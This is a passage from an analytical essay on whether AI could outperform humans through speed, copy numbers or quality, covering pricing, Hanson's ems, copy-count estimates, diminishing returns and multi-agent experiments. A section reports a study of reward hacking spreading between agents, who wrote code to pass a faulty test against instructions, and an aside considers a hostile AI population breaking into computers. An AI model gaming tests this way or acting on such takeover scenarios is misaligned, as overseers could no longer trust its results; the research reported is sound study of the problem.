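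No such conversion exists for human thought. People do much of their thinking without words, and a grandmaster may see at a glance a good move that would take a paragraph to justify. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning to reach the same move. At 80 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens take just over two minutes. The model is then about five times as fast as an expert who needs ten minutes for the problem, but takes about four times as long as one who needs thirty seconds.

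A token is also not a fixed amount of text. Build Fast with AI notes that Claude Opus 4.7 divides text differently from its predecessor and can use up to 35% more tokens for the same input. A model that switched to the new method but produced the same number of tokens per second could therefore write about a quarter fewer words in the same time. A fairer measure of thinking speed would be how long a model and an expert each take to finish the same task to the same standard, including false starts. The model's advantage on that measure could be far above or below 16, depending on the task.

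### What speed costs

Several companies now sell speed as a separate option. Vercel describes the fast version of Claude Opus 5 as the same model with more computing power for each request, so that answers of the same quality arrive sooner. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Sol at speeds up to 2.5 times higher and guarantees more than 80 tokens a second. Opus 4.8 can run 2.5 times faster for $50 per million output tokens instead of $25, according to Anthropic's May 2026 prices, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. GPT-6 Astra's fast version also costs twice as much, at $100 compared with the standard $50 listed in AIsa's *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-6 Astra*. Speed was more expensive at the start of the year, when Vercel's *Opus 4.6 Fast Mode available on AI Gateway* listed a price six times the standard rate.

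An instance of Opus 4.8 in fast mode produces 2.5 times as many tokens per hour as one at standard speed and costs twice as much per token, so an hour of its output costs five times as much. The same money would buy an hour of output from five standard-speed instances, which together would produce twice as many tokens as the fast one.

The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects a much better bargain for emulated human brains, or "ems". His ems closely match the per-mind ceiling, because each has the mental habits of the person whose brain was scanned, and nobody understands brains well enough to improve them by more than a few small adjustments. But owners can copy an em and choose its speed. Hanson thinks the cost of running one would be roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. An em that ran twice as fast would cost about twice as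 much per hour, so each thought would cost about the same.

This assumption depends on the brain doing an enormous number of slow things at once, which lets more hardware share the work of simulating it. *Scales*, a chapter of the book, gives two reasons why a million-fold speed-up seems feasible. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals in circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, at least a million times faster. The fastest circuits also switch about 10 billion times faster than a neuron reacts, so even if simulating one reaction took 10,000 switches, the em would run about a million times faster than the original brain. Energy and cooling could lower the practical limit. At low speeds, the cost of running an em stops falling in proportion to speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an em needs memory as well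 as computation, and slowing it down saves only on computation.

Today's language models fit this rule poorly. Each token depends on the ones before it, so extra hardware can shorten the work on one token but cannot produce a long answer all at once. Hanson's prices are a reasonable guide to what some future AI might cost, but current customers pay considerably more for speed.

Hanson expects most ems to run at about 1,000 times human speed, well below the feasible maximum, partly because of distance. At that speed, two ems would notice delays in conversation if they were more than about 15 kilometres apart, and travel across a city would seem extremely slow. Managers and programmers would run faster than other workers, since one fast mind can coordinate more tasks, and a very fast em might spend its whole subjective life building a single software system.

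Hanson argues that minds grow inflexible with experience and lose out to younger ones after a few subjective centuries. At 1,000 times human speed, three centuries pass in under four months. An operator could start again from an earlier copy, but would lose whatever the em had learned since. At ten times human speed, three centuries would take 30 years, so the example population would hardly face this problem.

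Hanson does not think that faster minds alone would speed up economic growth much. His em economy doubles every few weeks mainly because factories can produce new workers as quickly as they produce other equipment. This agrees with Amdahl's law, since an economy that still has to build things cannot grow much faster just because its workers think faster.

At Hanson's prices, the hardware for the example population could instead run ten million copies at human speed or ten thousand at 1,000 times human speed, for the same total amount of thinking. The ten thousand faster copies would be better for long serial tasks. At 2026 prices, a developer who pays for 2.5 times the speed gets half as much thinking for the money, so paying for speed makes sense mainly when the work has a deadline or is hard to divide.

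## What many copies of one mind gain from working together

A developer who cannot make one instance think much faster can still run more instances. Researchers estimate how many by dividing the developer's total computing power by the amount one instance uses. Chip sales and company reports give a fair idea of the total. The amount used per instance is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much text a model must generate to do what a person does in a day.

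### How many copies could run

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, starts from the roughly 19 trillion tokens a day that OpenAI could then generate with GPT-5. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so this output would match 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses, gives about 100,000 workers.

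Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make a similar calculation for AI researchers. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and they cite a test in which models used an average of 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. That gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the token figure is off by up to a factor of ten either way. They assume that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as current models. If it cost a hundred times more, the central figure would fall to 200,000, still far more than the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

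Other estimates cover the whole industry. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could make with the high-bandwidth memory projected to ship from 2025 to 2027, since its supply limits chip production. They then multiply by the number of instances each chip could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million simultaneous instances of the best current models, or about 1.9 billion of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Karnofsky's capped version of the argument involves several hundred million copies. The example population has one million, although each runs at ten times human speed.

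The number of instances also depends on how much input each one has to process. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the Nvidia chips that made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. An instance midway through a long project needs a lot of background, so the lower figure is probably more relevant. At 35 tokens a second per instance, it would support about 14 million instances.

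All these numbers are growing quickly, so a million copies is a modest assumption by current estimates. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6 times. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the past decade continued for another, better chips, larger investments and more efficient software would allow ten billion instances for every one that can run today. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run a million copies at 50 times human speed. Those copies would be superintelligent, but their number and speed are close to those of the example population.

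### Diminishing returns to parallel researchers

Doubling the number of researchers on a problem rarely doubles the rate of progress. Some of them will have the same idea at the same time, as happened when several groups raced to find the structure of DNA. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses the economists' name for this, the "stepping on toes effect". The usual way to represent it is with an exponent, the Greek letter lambda. If *L* researchers work in parallel, their effective labour is

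*L*^λ.

When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their effective labour. At 0.7, doubling the number multiplies effective labour by 1.6, and at 0.4 by only 1.3. A million copies therefore provide about 16,000 times the effective labour of one copy at λ = 0.7, and about 250 times at λ = 0.4.

A tenfold speed-up makes progress ten times as fast, apart from any time spent waiting for events in the outside world, because each researcher does ten times as much work without any new colleagues to coordinate with. Speed is therefore a better use of hardware than adding more copies if cost rises only in proportion to speed, as Hanson expects for brain emulations. The table compares three ways of using the same hardware. One unit is the progress a single expert would make working day and night at human speed.

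| Use of the hardware | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million copies at human speed | 630 | 79,000 | 10 million |
| 1 million copies at 10 times human speed | 2,500 | 160,000 | 10 million |
| 10,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed | 40,000 | 630,000 | 10 million |

Nobody knows the right value of λ. In debates about automated AI research, 0.7 is a moderate assumption and 0.4 is about the lowest that people use. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) caps λ at 1 because it treats λ as a penalty. But Chan and colleagues got 1.40 when they averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research. Taken literally, this means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, and that a million researchers achieve 250 million times as much as one.

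That is hard to believe, and the data have several weaknesses. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew over the same period, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from better hardware. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting people who had published papers in each field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Models of this kind have been reliable, at best, for growth of a few per cent a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the human research workforce grows by no more than 4% a year and that AI research effort could grow at least 300 times faster.

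The longer history of science is no easier to interpret. In the discussion below Grace's *Superintelligence 5*, one participant reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen 1,000- to 10,000-fold from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists had probably risen by about as much, so total output had stayed flat, as if λ were close to zero. Others replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that many people could do the first experiments, but that a few years later a publishable paper might require stacking layers of graphene and boron nitride without a flaw and placing wires in exact positions.

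Growth models use a separate parameter for ideas becoming harder to find, so a fall in output per scientist is not enough to determine λ. The physicist also asked whether science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. A λ near zero implies that it would, which hardly anyone believes. This rules out the most pessimistic reading but leaves a very wide range of possible values for λ.

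The penalty also applies mainly to research. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least make everything twice, whereas a second copy of the same scientific paper is worth almost nothing. Much of what a hostile population of AIs might do is more like factory production, since a million copies could each break into a different computer or talk to a different person without duplicating another's work.

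### What copies have that human teams lack

Estimates of λ are based on human researchers, and copies of an AI should be easier to organise. The copies start with the same training and can share a trained specialist's memory. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, notes that they can also exchange code, experiment records and results in a form that other copies can use immediately. Unlike human researchers, they presumably would not leave to found competing companies and keep their discoveries secret from former colleagues. Some economic models suggest that this alone would greatly speed up technological progress.

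Copies that communicate quickly still have to choose what to communicate. Suppose each of a million copies writes a 1,000-word report every day. A copy that did nothing but read, at ten times the human rate of 240 words a minute, would get through about 3,500 reports a day, or 0.35% of the total. The copies would still need summaries, specialists and some way to decide who should know what. Human scientists have the same problem. Another comment on Grace's post observed that total reading in a field grows only in proportion to the number of researchers, and that most of it goes to a small share of the papers.

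*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ both people and AI, scores workers separately on competence at their tasks and skill at coordination. In its worked example, ordinary human staff score 0.75 for coordination and specialist coordinators score 0.97. At a score of 1, output per worker rises as the firm grows but never exceeds about 5.75 times the workers' competence. The paper calls an AI "supercooperative" if it scores above 1 for coordination without being exceptionally competent at the tasks themselves. Even if there is a limit to how expert a single mind can be, organisations of such AIs could do far better than human ones. Whether copies would coordinate that well is an empirical question, and identical training does not guarantee it.

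### Shared errors

Identical training becomes a disadvantage when the copies have to make a judgement. A million copies with the same blind spot will all be wrong in the same direction, so their mistakes won't cancel out the way those of a million people guessing independently tend to.

Statistics offers a way to measure the loss. Suppose that *N* experts each estimate some quantity, and that their errors have variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has variance σ²/*N*. If the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ (rho), the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*. This is the variance that a smaller group of independent experts would achieve, and the size of that group is

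*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

When ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated and all *N* experts count, but when ρ is 1, everyone makes the same error and the group is equivalent to one expert. Adding copies can never raise the equivalent number of independent experts above 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, ten copies are equivalent to 5.3 independent experts, a hundred to 9.2, and a million to just under ten.

For example, if a company asks experts how long a project will take, and each estimate is typically off by ten months, the average of ten independent estimates would be off by about three months. The average from a million copies of one expert, with errors that correlate at 0.1, would also be off by about three months.

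The correlation between real copies' errors depends on the question. It may be small where mistakes come from random slips, and close to 1 where something is missing from the training data. At ρ = 0.5, a million copies would be worth only two independent judges. Human experts share errors too, since they read the same textbooks and follow the same fashions, so copies should be compared with a real profession, not with perfectly independent minds. Trammell still considers the lack of variety a severe limitation of current AI. Even if every instance of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, their similarity could slow them down. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, because Einstein never accepted that chance plays a fundamental part in the theory, and ninety-nine people with the same instincts would have been unlikely to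 change his mind.

Trammell expects that further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because artificial neural networks are much easier to reshape than brains. The team members would then no longer be copies of one mind, but each could still remain below the per-mind ceiling.

### Repeated attempts

Numbers are most useful when many copies can try the same problem and someone can tell which attempt has worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

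1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If an expert has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each try, a thousand tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution, and five thousand have a chance of more than 99%. If the odds are one in a million, the million copies in the example have a 63% chance when each tries once.

Making many attempts at a problem helps only if the copies can recognise a correct solution among them. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and a programmer can run code to see whether it works. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI found and validated nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that would let a user gain unauthorised privileges. Military strategies and forecasts of public opinion can't be tested this way in advance.

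When correct answers are rare, even a good test may accept mostly wrong ones. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct, and the test accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. A thousand attempts would then yield about one correct answer and ten wrong ones that pass the test, so only about 9% of the accepted answers would be right. Adding copies would produce more accepted answers without changing that percentage. To raise it, the copies would need a stricter test or more time to examine each answer.

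The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful when copies make them. An average success rate of 0.1% across a thousand problems could mean that a copy has a small chance at each, or that it always solves one and never solves the other 999. In the second case, a thousand more attempts at an unsolved problem would achieve nothing, because *p* for that problem is zero. Different instructions, tools or starting points might raise it slightly above zero, and more copies would then help. But if a problem requires an idea that no mind of this quality can have, copying the mind will not produce it. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius, although each member of the example population is as good as the best human experts.

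### A ceiling on how many copies can work at once

Under the exponent λ, each extra researcher speeds up progress by less than the one before, but enough researchers could still make it arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers work on it, they will not finish in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process.

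Trammell's model therefore adds a second ingredient, "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets people or AIs divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, since engineers could use it to test many changes at once. So would software for managing teams of AI agents. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, determines how much effective research gets done. If current tools let only 50,000 researchers work usefully on a problem, the other 950,000 copies in the example population would add nothing to it, though they could work on 19 other problems of the same size.

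Trammell sees two causes of the ceiling in AI research. Training runs and experiments contain long chains of computation in which each step depends on the last, so the limit behind Amdahl's law applies however many experiments run in parallel. Researchers also have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and spread themselves across promising directions. They can't avoid these limits by trying everything at once, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many to store or test.

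The ceiling matters most for predictions of an intelligence explosion, in which AI researchers improve the software that runs them and so increase their own numbers. Forecasters usually judge whether this would accelerate by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. They express the result as a ratio, *r*, and expect acceleration if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, although the 90% intervals for two of them extend below 1. Trammell argues that even a reliable value above 1 would not settle the matter, because the outcome also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

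- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the ceiling does not get in the way and the usual forecasts stand.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

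Past data are little help in judging which case is likely. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held science back more than any difficulty in using them, so the ceiling has rarely been visible. Researchers could look for it directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work. The researchers could then measure how far better coordination tools moved that point.

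Trammell still expects automated research to bring a technological explosion, and does not claim that the ceiling will necessarily delay one. Trammell also expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together when AI replaces people, because copies are much easier to coordinate. That jump matters more for the example population than the three cases do. The population's size is fixed, so what it could achieve depends much more on how high the ceiling is when it starts work than on how fast the ceiling rises over the following years.

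### One fast mind or many slower ones

Grace claims in *Superintelligence 5* that one fast mind can match a comparable group. This claim is weakest when the group's members think differently from one another. Grace suggests that a fast mind could try different approaches in turn, but this works better for knowledge than for judgement. A mind running a hundred times faster than a person could study physics and then biology and lose little by learning them in sequence, but it would find it harder to escape its own habits of thought. Given a hundred times as long to think, Einstein would still have had the same instincts, and his successive attempts would probably have shared many of the same errors.

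This is a reason to prefer a mixed group to one fast mind, but it doesn't apply to a million copies of the same mind, because they also share the same instincts. Grace's claim is therefore strongest for the example population without its speed advantage. A single copy running a million times faster could do nearly everything a million copies at human speed could, and would be far better at serial work. Memory might be an exception, because a million copies can each keep a different project in mind, while the single fast copy would have to reread its notes whenever it switched projects.

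In practice, developers can't choose between those two options. They can run a million instances by buying enough chips, but no known method makes one language model think a million times faster than a person. The example population has a million copies, each thinking ten times faster than a person. Even after the penalty for working in parallel, the number of copies contributes more than the tenfold speed-up on any research problem where λ is above about 0.17. At λ = 0.4, it contributes 25 times as much. On work that must be done one step at a time, the extra copies contribute nothing, and the population is only ten times faster than a single expert.

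## What experiments with teams of AI agents show

Researchers can test the value of extra copies directly by giving the same task to one AI agent and to a team of agents that all run on the same model. The comparison is fair only if the team and the single agent can do the same total amount of work. Otherwise, a team of four may win only because it did four times as much work, and the single agent might have done just as well with four times as long.

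*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. A whole team had the same maximum number of steps as a single agent. The study tested four ways of organising a team. Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers at the end. Centralised teams had a coordinator that handed out subtasks and checked the results. In decentralised teams every agent could talk to every other, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

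The table gives average success rates across the models.

| Task | One agent | Best type of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Finding information across websites | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Routine office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |
| Computer administration by typed commands | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% |
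| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |

Kim and colleagues explain the two extremes by how well the work divides. In financial analysis, one agent can read the news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting is serial work. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team split this into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although the first two took almost no effort. The total budget was fixed, so every message between agents left less for the task. The extra agents made the results worse, whereas they had been expected only to be no help with serial work.

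Over all six sets of tasks, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents, but that average depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Kim and colleagues also estimate that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. A cautious reader might not put much weight on this threshold, because it rests on only six kinds of task and the office tasks are an exception to it.

The Minecraft tasks are also above 45%, but they have to be done step by step, which would explain the loss even if there were no threshold. For the software and command-line tasks, each combination of model and team faced only 20 problems, so differences of 2% could easily be due to chance.

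Independent teams did worst overall, with an average success rate of 37.0% against 46.6% for single agents. This is only weak evidence against making repeated attempts, because these teams had no step for choosing the best answer. Kim and colleagues also report error amplification of 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised teams, figures that estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures. Teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

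### Agents trained to work in teams

Kim and colleagues decided in advance how each team would work. Mollick (2026), who teaches management, writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had expected people would need to design such teams carefully, much as they build a company. He now thinks he was wrong and that AI can learn to organise work by itself.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to divide work among sub-agents. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a coordinating agent learns how many sub-agents to create, what each should do and when. Moonshot trained it on tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as searching many sources at once, so that dividing the work helped. According to Kimi's launch announcement, the model can create up to 100 sub-agents and use tools such as web search up to 1,500 times.

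Teams scored higher than single agents on all three tests that Moonshot reports. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, the score rose from 60.6% to 78.4%. On WideSearch, which requires collecting information from many sources, it rose from 72.7% to 79.0%. On Moonshot's own test, designed to reward parallel work, it rose from 41.6% to 58.3%.

Most of the gain on BrowseComp seems to have come from working around a memory limit. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and a single agent that ran out of room failed the task. When Moonshot let the agent discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, which cut the team's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. The team also had a larger budget, because each sub-agent could take up to 100 steps of its own. A single agent with the team's total budget might have closed the remaining gap. The example population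 would probably gain less from this use of teams than current agents do, because a human expert can already keep track of a project for months.

The saving in time is clearer. On WideSearch, teams reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and their advantage grew as the target score rose. A team reached 70% in less time than a single agent took to reach 30%. The gain is substantial but far short of a hundredfold, even though the system can use a hundred sub-agents.

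### The cost of finishing sooner

Ord's essay *Swarm scaling* (2026) treats a team of agents as another way to spend more computation on a problem. Clark (2026) summarises its main results in *Import AI 475*. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so by working in parallel they could in theory finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents improved performance about as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens.

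These results give a value of λ, the exponent for diminishing returns to parallel work, for AI agents instead of human researchers. A gain of three to five times from ten times as many agents corresponds to a λ between about 0.48 and 0.70, close to the range of 0.4 to 0.7 that people often assume for human research. So far, the advantages that copies have over human teams do not seem to have made them much better than people at working in parallel.

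If the same pattern held for a million agents, together they would match one agent writing about 730 to 15,600 times as many tokens. This is an enormous extrapolation. It is also a poor guide to how much better the answers would be, because current agents gain less and less from writing more. A team would still be valuable to anyone in a hurry, since a single agent would need at least 730 times as long to do equivalent work.

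Ord had hoped λ would be lower for AI agents. Clark takes the result to mean that teams of agents could make an intelligence explosion more likely, even though they use computation less efficiently than a single agent does.

The best size for a team may be quite small when computation is expensive. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports tests in which agents developed web applications. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. Total token use kept growing. These figures measure only token use, so a larger team might still be worthwhile if it finished earlier or built something better.

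### Weak agents in a well-organised group

A different kind of experiment starts with agents that are too limited to do a task alone. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) ran populations of agents on one unchanged model and gave each agent different instructions. In mathematics, agents could write only about 128 tokens at a time, and in financial research each agent had only one of four tools.

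The agents coordinated through a market. At each step, agents whose instructions fitted the situation bid for the next action, and the highest bidder took it. The winner paid its bid to the previous agent and kept any reward for completing the task. An agent could earn money by finishing a problem or by leaving it in a state that another agent would pay to continue from. Agents that went bankrupt disappeared, and new agents had instructions modeled on those of successful ones.

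With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the population's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run and 43.9% on average. The same model scores 51.9% as a single agent without restrictions, so on average the populations did worse than one such agent.

The results were better in financial research, where the population's score rose from 45% to 60% after 30 training tasks. A single agent with all four tools scored 45%, but it had no chance to learn from the training tasks. A fairer comparison is with a system of unrestricted agents that could improve themselves, which scored 50%, as did a group of restricted agents that debated. Changing the market's rents and rewards lowered the average mathematics score to between 39.0% and 41.8%, which suggests that the rules mattered as well as the number of agents.

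In mathematics, the market mostly recovered ability that the model had before Qi and colleagues restricted it. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether copies of one model can achieve more together than the sum of their separate efforts. They think much of the benefit today comes from doing work in parallel. Human groups gain a great deal from specialists, but agents in current teams often differ only in their instructions.

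### Problems that one agent never solves

Researchers could test whether teams can solve problems that are beyond a single agent by letting one agent make many attempts with the team's total budget, then giving the team the problems it never solved. None of these experiments did this. The financial tasks in Kim and colleagues' study come closest, because the budgets were matched and the success rate rose from 35% with a single agent to 63% with teams. Teams must have solved many tasks that a single agent typically fails. But an agent that fails a task once may succeed on the next attempt, so the teams could simply have been more reliable.

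The evidence that teams finish sooner, and are more reliable when work divides well, is stronger than the evidence that they can solve problems no single instance could. Gains in speed and reliability are much less than Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence requires. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents will bring dramatic gains in ability. The experiments do not settle this for the example population, whose members are far more capable and vastly more numerous than the agents in most of these tests.

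Two deployments come closer in scale, although neither was a controlled experiment. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The search took nearly 20,000 agent-hours, so one agent working at the same rate would have needed more than two years.

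People disagree about whether the finding was new and how much humans guided the search. Even if Anthropic's account is right, the search mainly shows what many agents can achieve on work that is easy to divide, since each agent can examine a different part of a database.

OpenAI's deployment was about ten times as large, with roughly 10,000 agents working on a mathematical problem. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, cites it as a reason to outlaw large swarms, arguing that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. VentureBeat, to which Davenport links, reported that OpenAI solved the problem but could not rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data. In both cases it is hard to separate what the agents contributed from what people had already done, and harder still to tell how much depended on the number of agents.

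### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can also pick up one another's faults. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, following plans fixed in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty, so correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. Some agents cheated by writing code specifically to pass that test, although their instructions forbade this.

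When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

This is a serious problem for catching faults by having copies check one another. Suppose three agents work on a problem and each has an independent 7% chance of cheating. At least two will cheat in about 1.4% of cases, so a majority will nearly always be honest. If all three have seen a cheat accepted and each now has a 94% chance of cheating, a majority will cheat in about 99% of cases. Faults that were mostly independent at the start can thus become strongly correlated.

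Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Agents may have taken acceptance of a cheat as permission, but even a rejected cheat's code showed them how to pass a test that honest work could not pass.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels. One agent in each network cheated on purpose in every round. The share of cheaters among the others rose from 11% after the first round of exposure to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters after three rounds was 12%.

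The effect was tested only on programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating also carried over unevenly to new problems. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

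The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. A population of copies can therefore be uniformly resistant to a particular fault or uniformly prone to it. It may be hard to tell which by testing one copy at a time, since the agents in Vaid's study that cheated most readily in groups had seldom cheated alone.

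## Whether better minds can do what speed and numbers cannot

Quality superintelligence adds something to speed and numbers only if there are problems that human-level minds cannot solve, no matter how much time or how many attempts they have. It is surprisingly hard to show that any such problem exists.

### The fast dog

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed would reach any human insight even in a thousand years of its own time, but thought it might do better if someone rewired it first. Many dogs' minds working together would presumably not reach human insight either.

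Bostrom makes a similar point by comparing humans with other animals, which have no complex language, make only simple tools and plan only a short way ahead. He doubts that a lack of speed or numbers fully explains these limits. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than ours. He also gives the example of people who cannot recognise a tune but have normal general intelligence, which suggests that some faculties depend on specialised circuits in the brain.

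However, people can often work around a missing faculty. Those who can't recognise faces learn to identify their friends by hair, walk or voice, and someone who can't recognise a tune could still compare two pieces of sheet music note by note. This is slower, and it depends on someone having invented musical notation, but it is possible.

A true gap in quality would mean that each attempt at some problem had no chance of success. In practice, no chance is hard to distinguish from a very small one. If a thousand independent attempts all fail, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the chance of success is below about 0.3% per attempt. At 0.3%, a million copies trying once each would solve the problem about 3,000 times. Even a million failures are compatible with a chance of three in a million, and at that rate another million attempts would have a 95% chance of producing a solution.

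### A person with pencil and paper

There is also a general argument that humans face no such barrier. In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules, and showed that one version could do any computation that the others could. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow the same rules. If a superintelligent AI is a computer program, a person could in principle work through it by hand and get the same answers, only much more slowly.

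The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can come to understand anything that can be understood. An AI might think faster or hold more in memory, but people could gain the same advantages from technology, so Deutsch thinks there can't be a higher kind of mind. The fast dog is no objection to this view, because he thinks that dogs are not universal explainers and that there are no degrees of being one.

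The argument's weak point is its assumption that there is only one such threshold. Computing is a precedent for a single threshold, because adding new instructions to a universal computer does not let it compute anything it couldn't compute before. But Turing could prove his result because he had an exact definition of a computation. Nobody has an equally exact definition of an explanation, so the claim that humans can reach every explanation remains a conjecture.

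Even if Deutsch is right, a task that is possible in principle may take an enormous amount of time. Suppose a language model performs 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation a second would need about 6,300 years to do the same. The example population could divide the operations among a million copies, each working ten times faster than a person, and finish in about five and a half hours. An answer of 10,000 tokens would still take more than six years.

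The copies would run the program on a computer instead of working it through with pencils, and would have their answer in minutes. But they might lack the program, and this is the main reply to the pencil-and-paper argument in the discussion below Grace's *Superintelligence 5*. One participant imagined giving an extremely fast universal computer to a monkey. The monkey might know that it wanted unlimited bananas, but would have no idea how to use the computer to get them. The participant expected to do better than the monkey, but still not to find a really good strategy for changing the world. Another participant distinguished between carrying out the right procedure and working out what it is. The pencil-and-paper argument shows only that people can carry it out.

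A different reply is that a faster computer shortens every task in the same proportion, while a better method may make no difference to most tasks but suddenly bring one within reach. The participant who made this reply gave the example of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. For a long time, no fast method guaranteed much more than half of the best possible number of links. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published one that guarantees about 88%.

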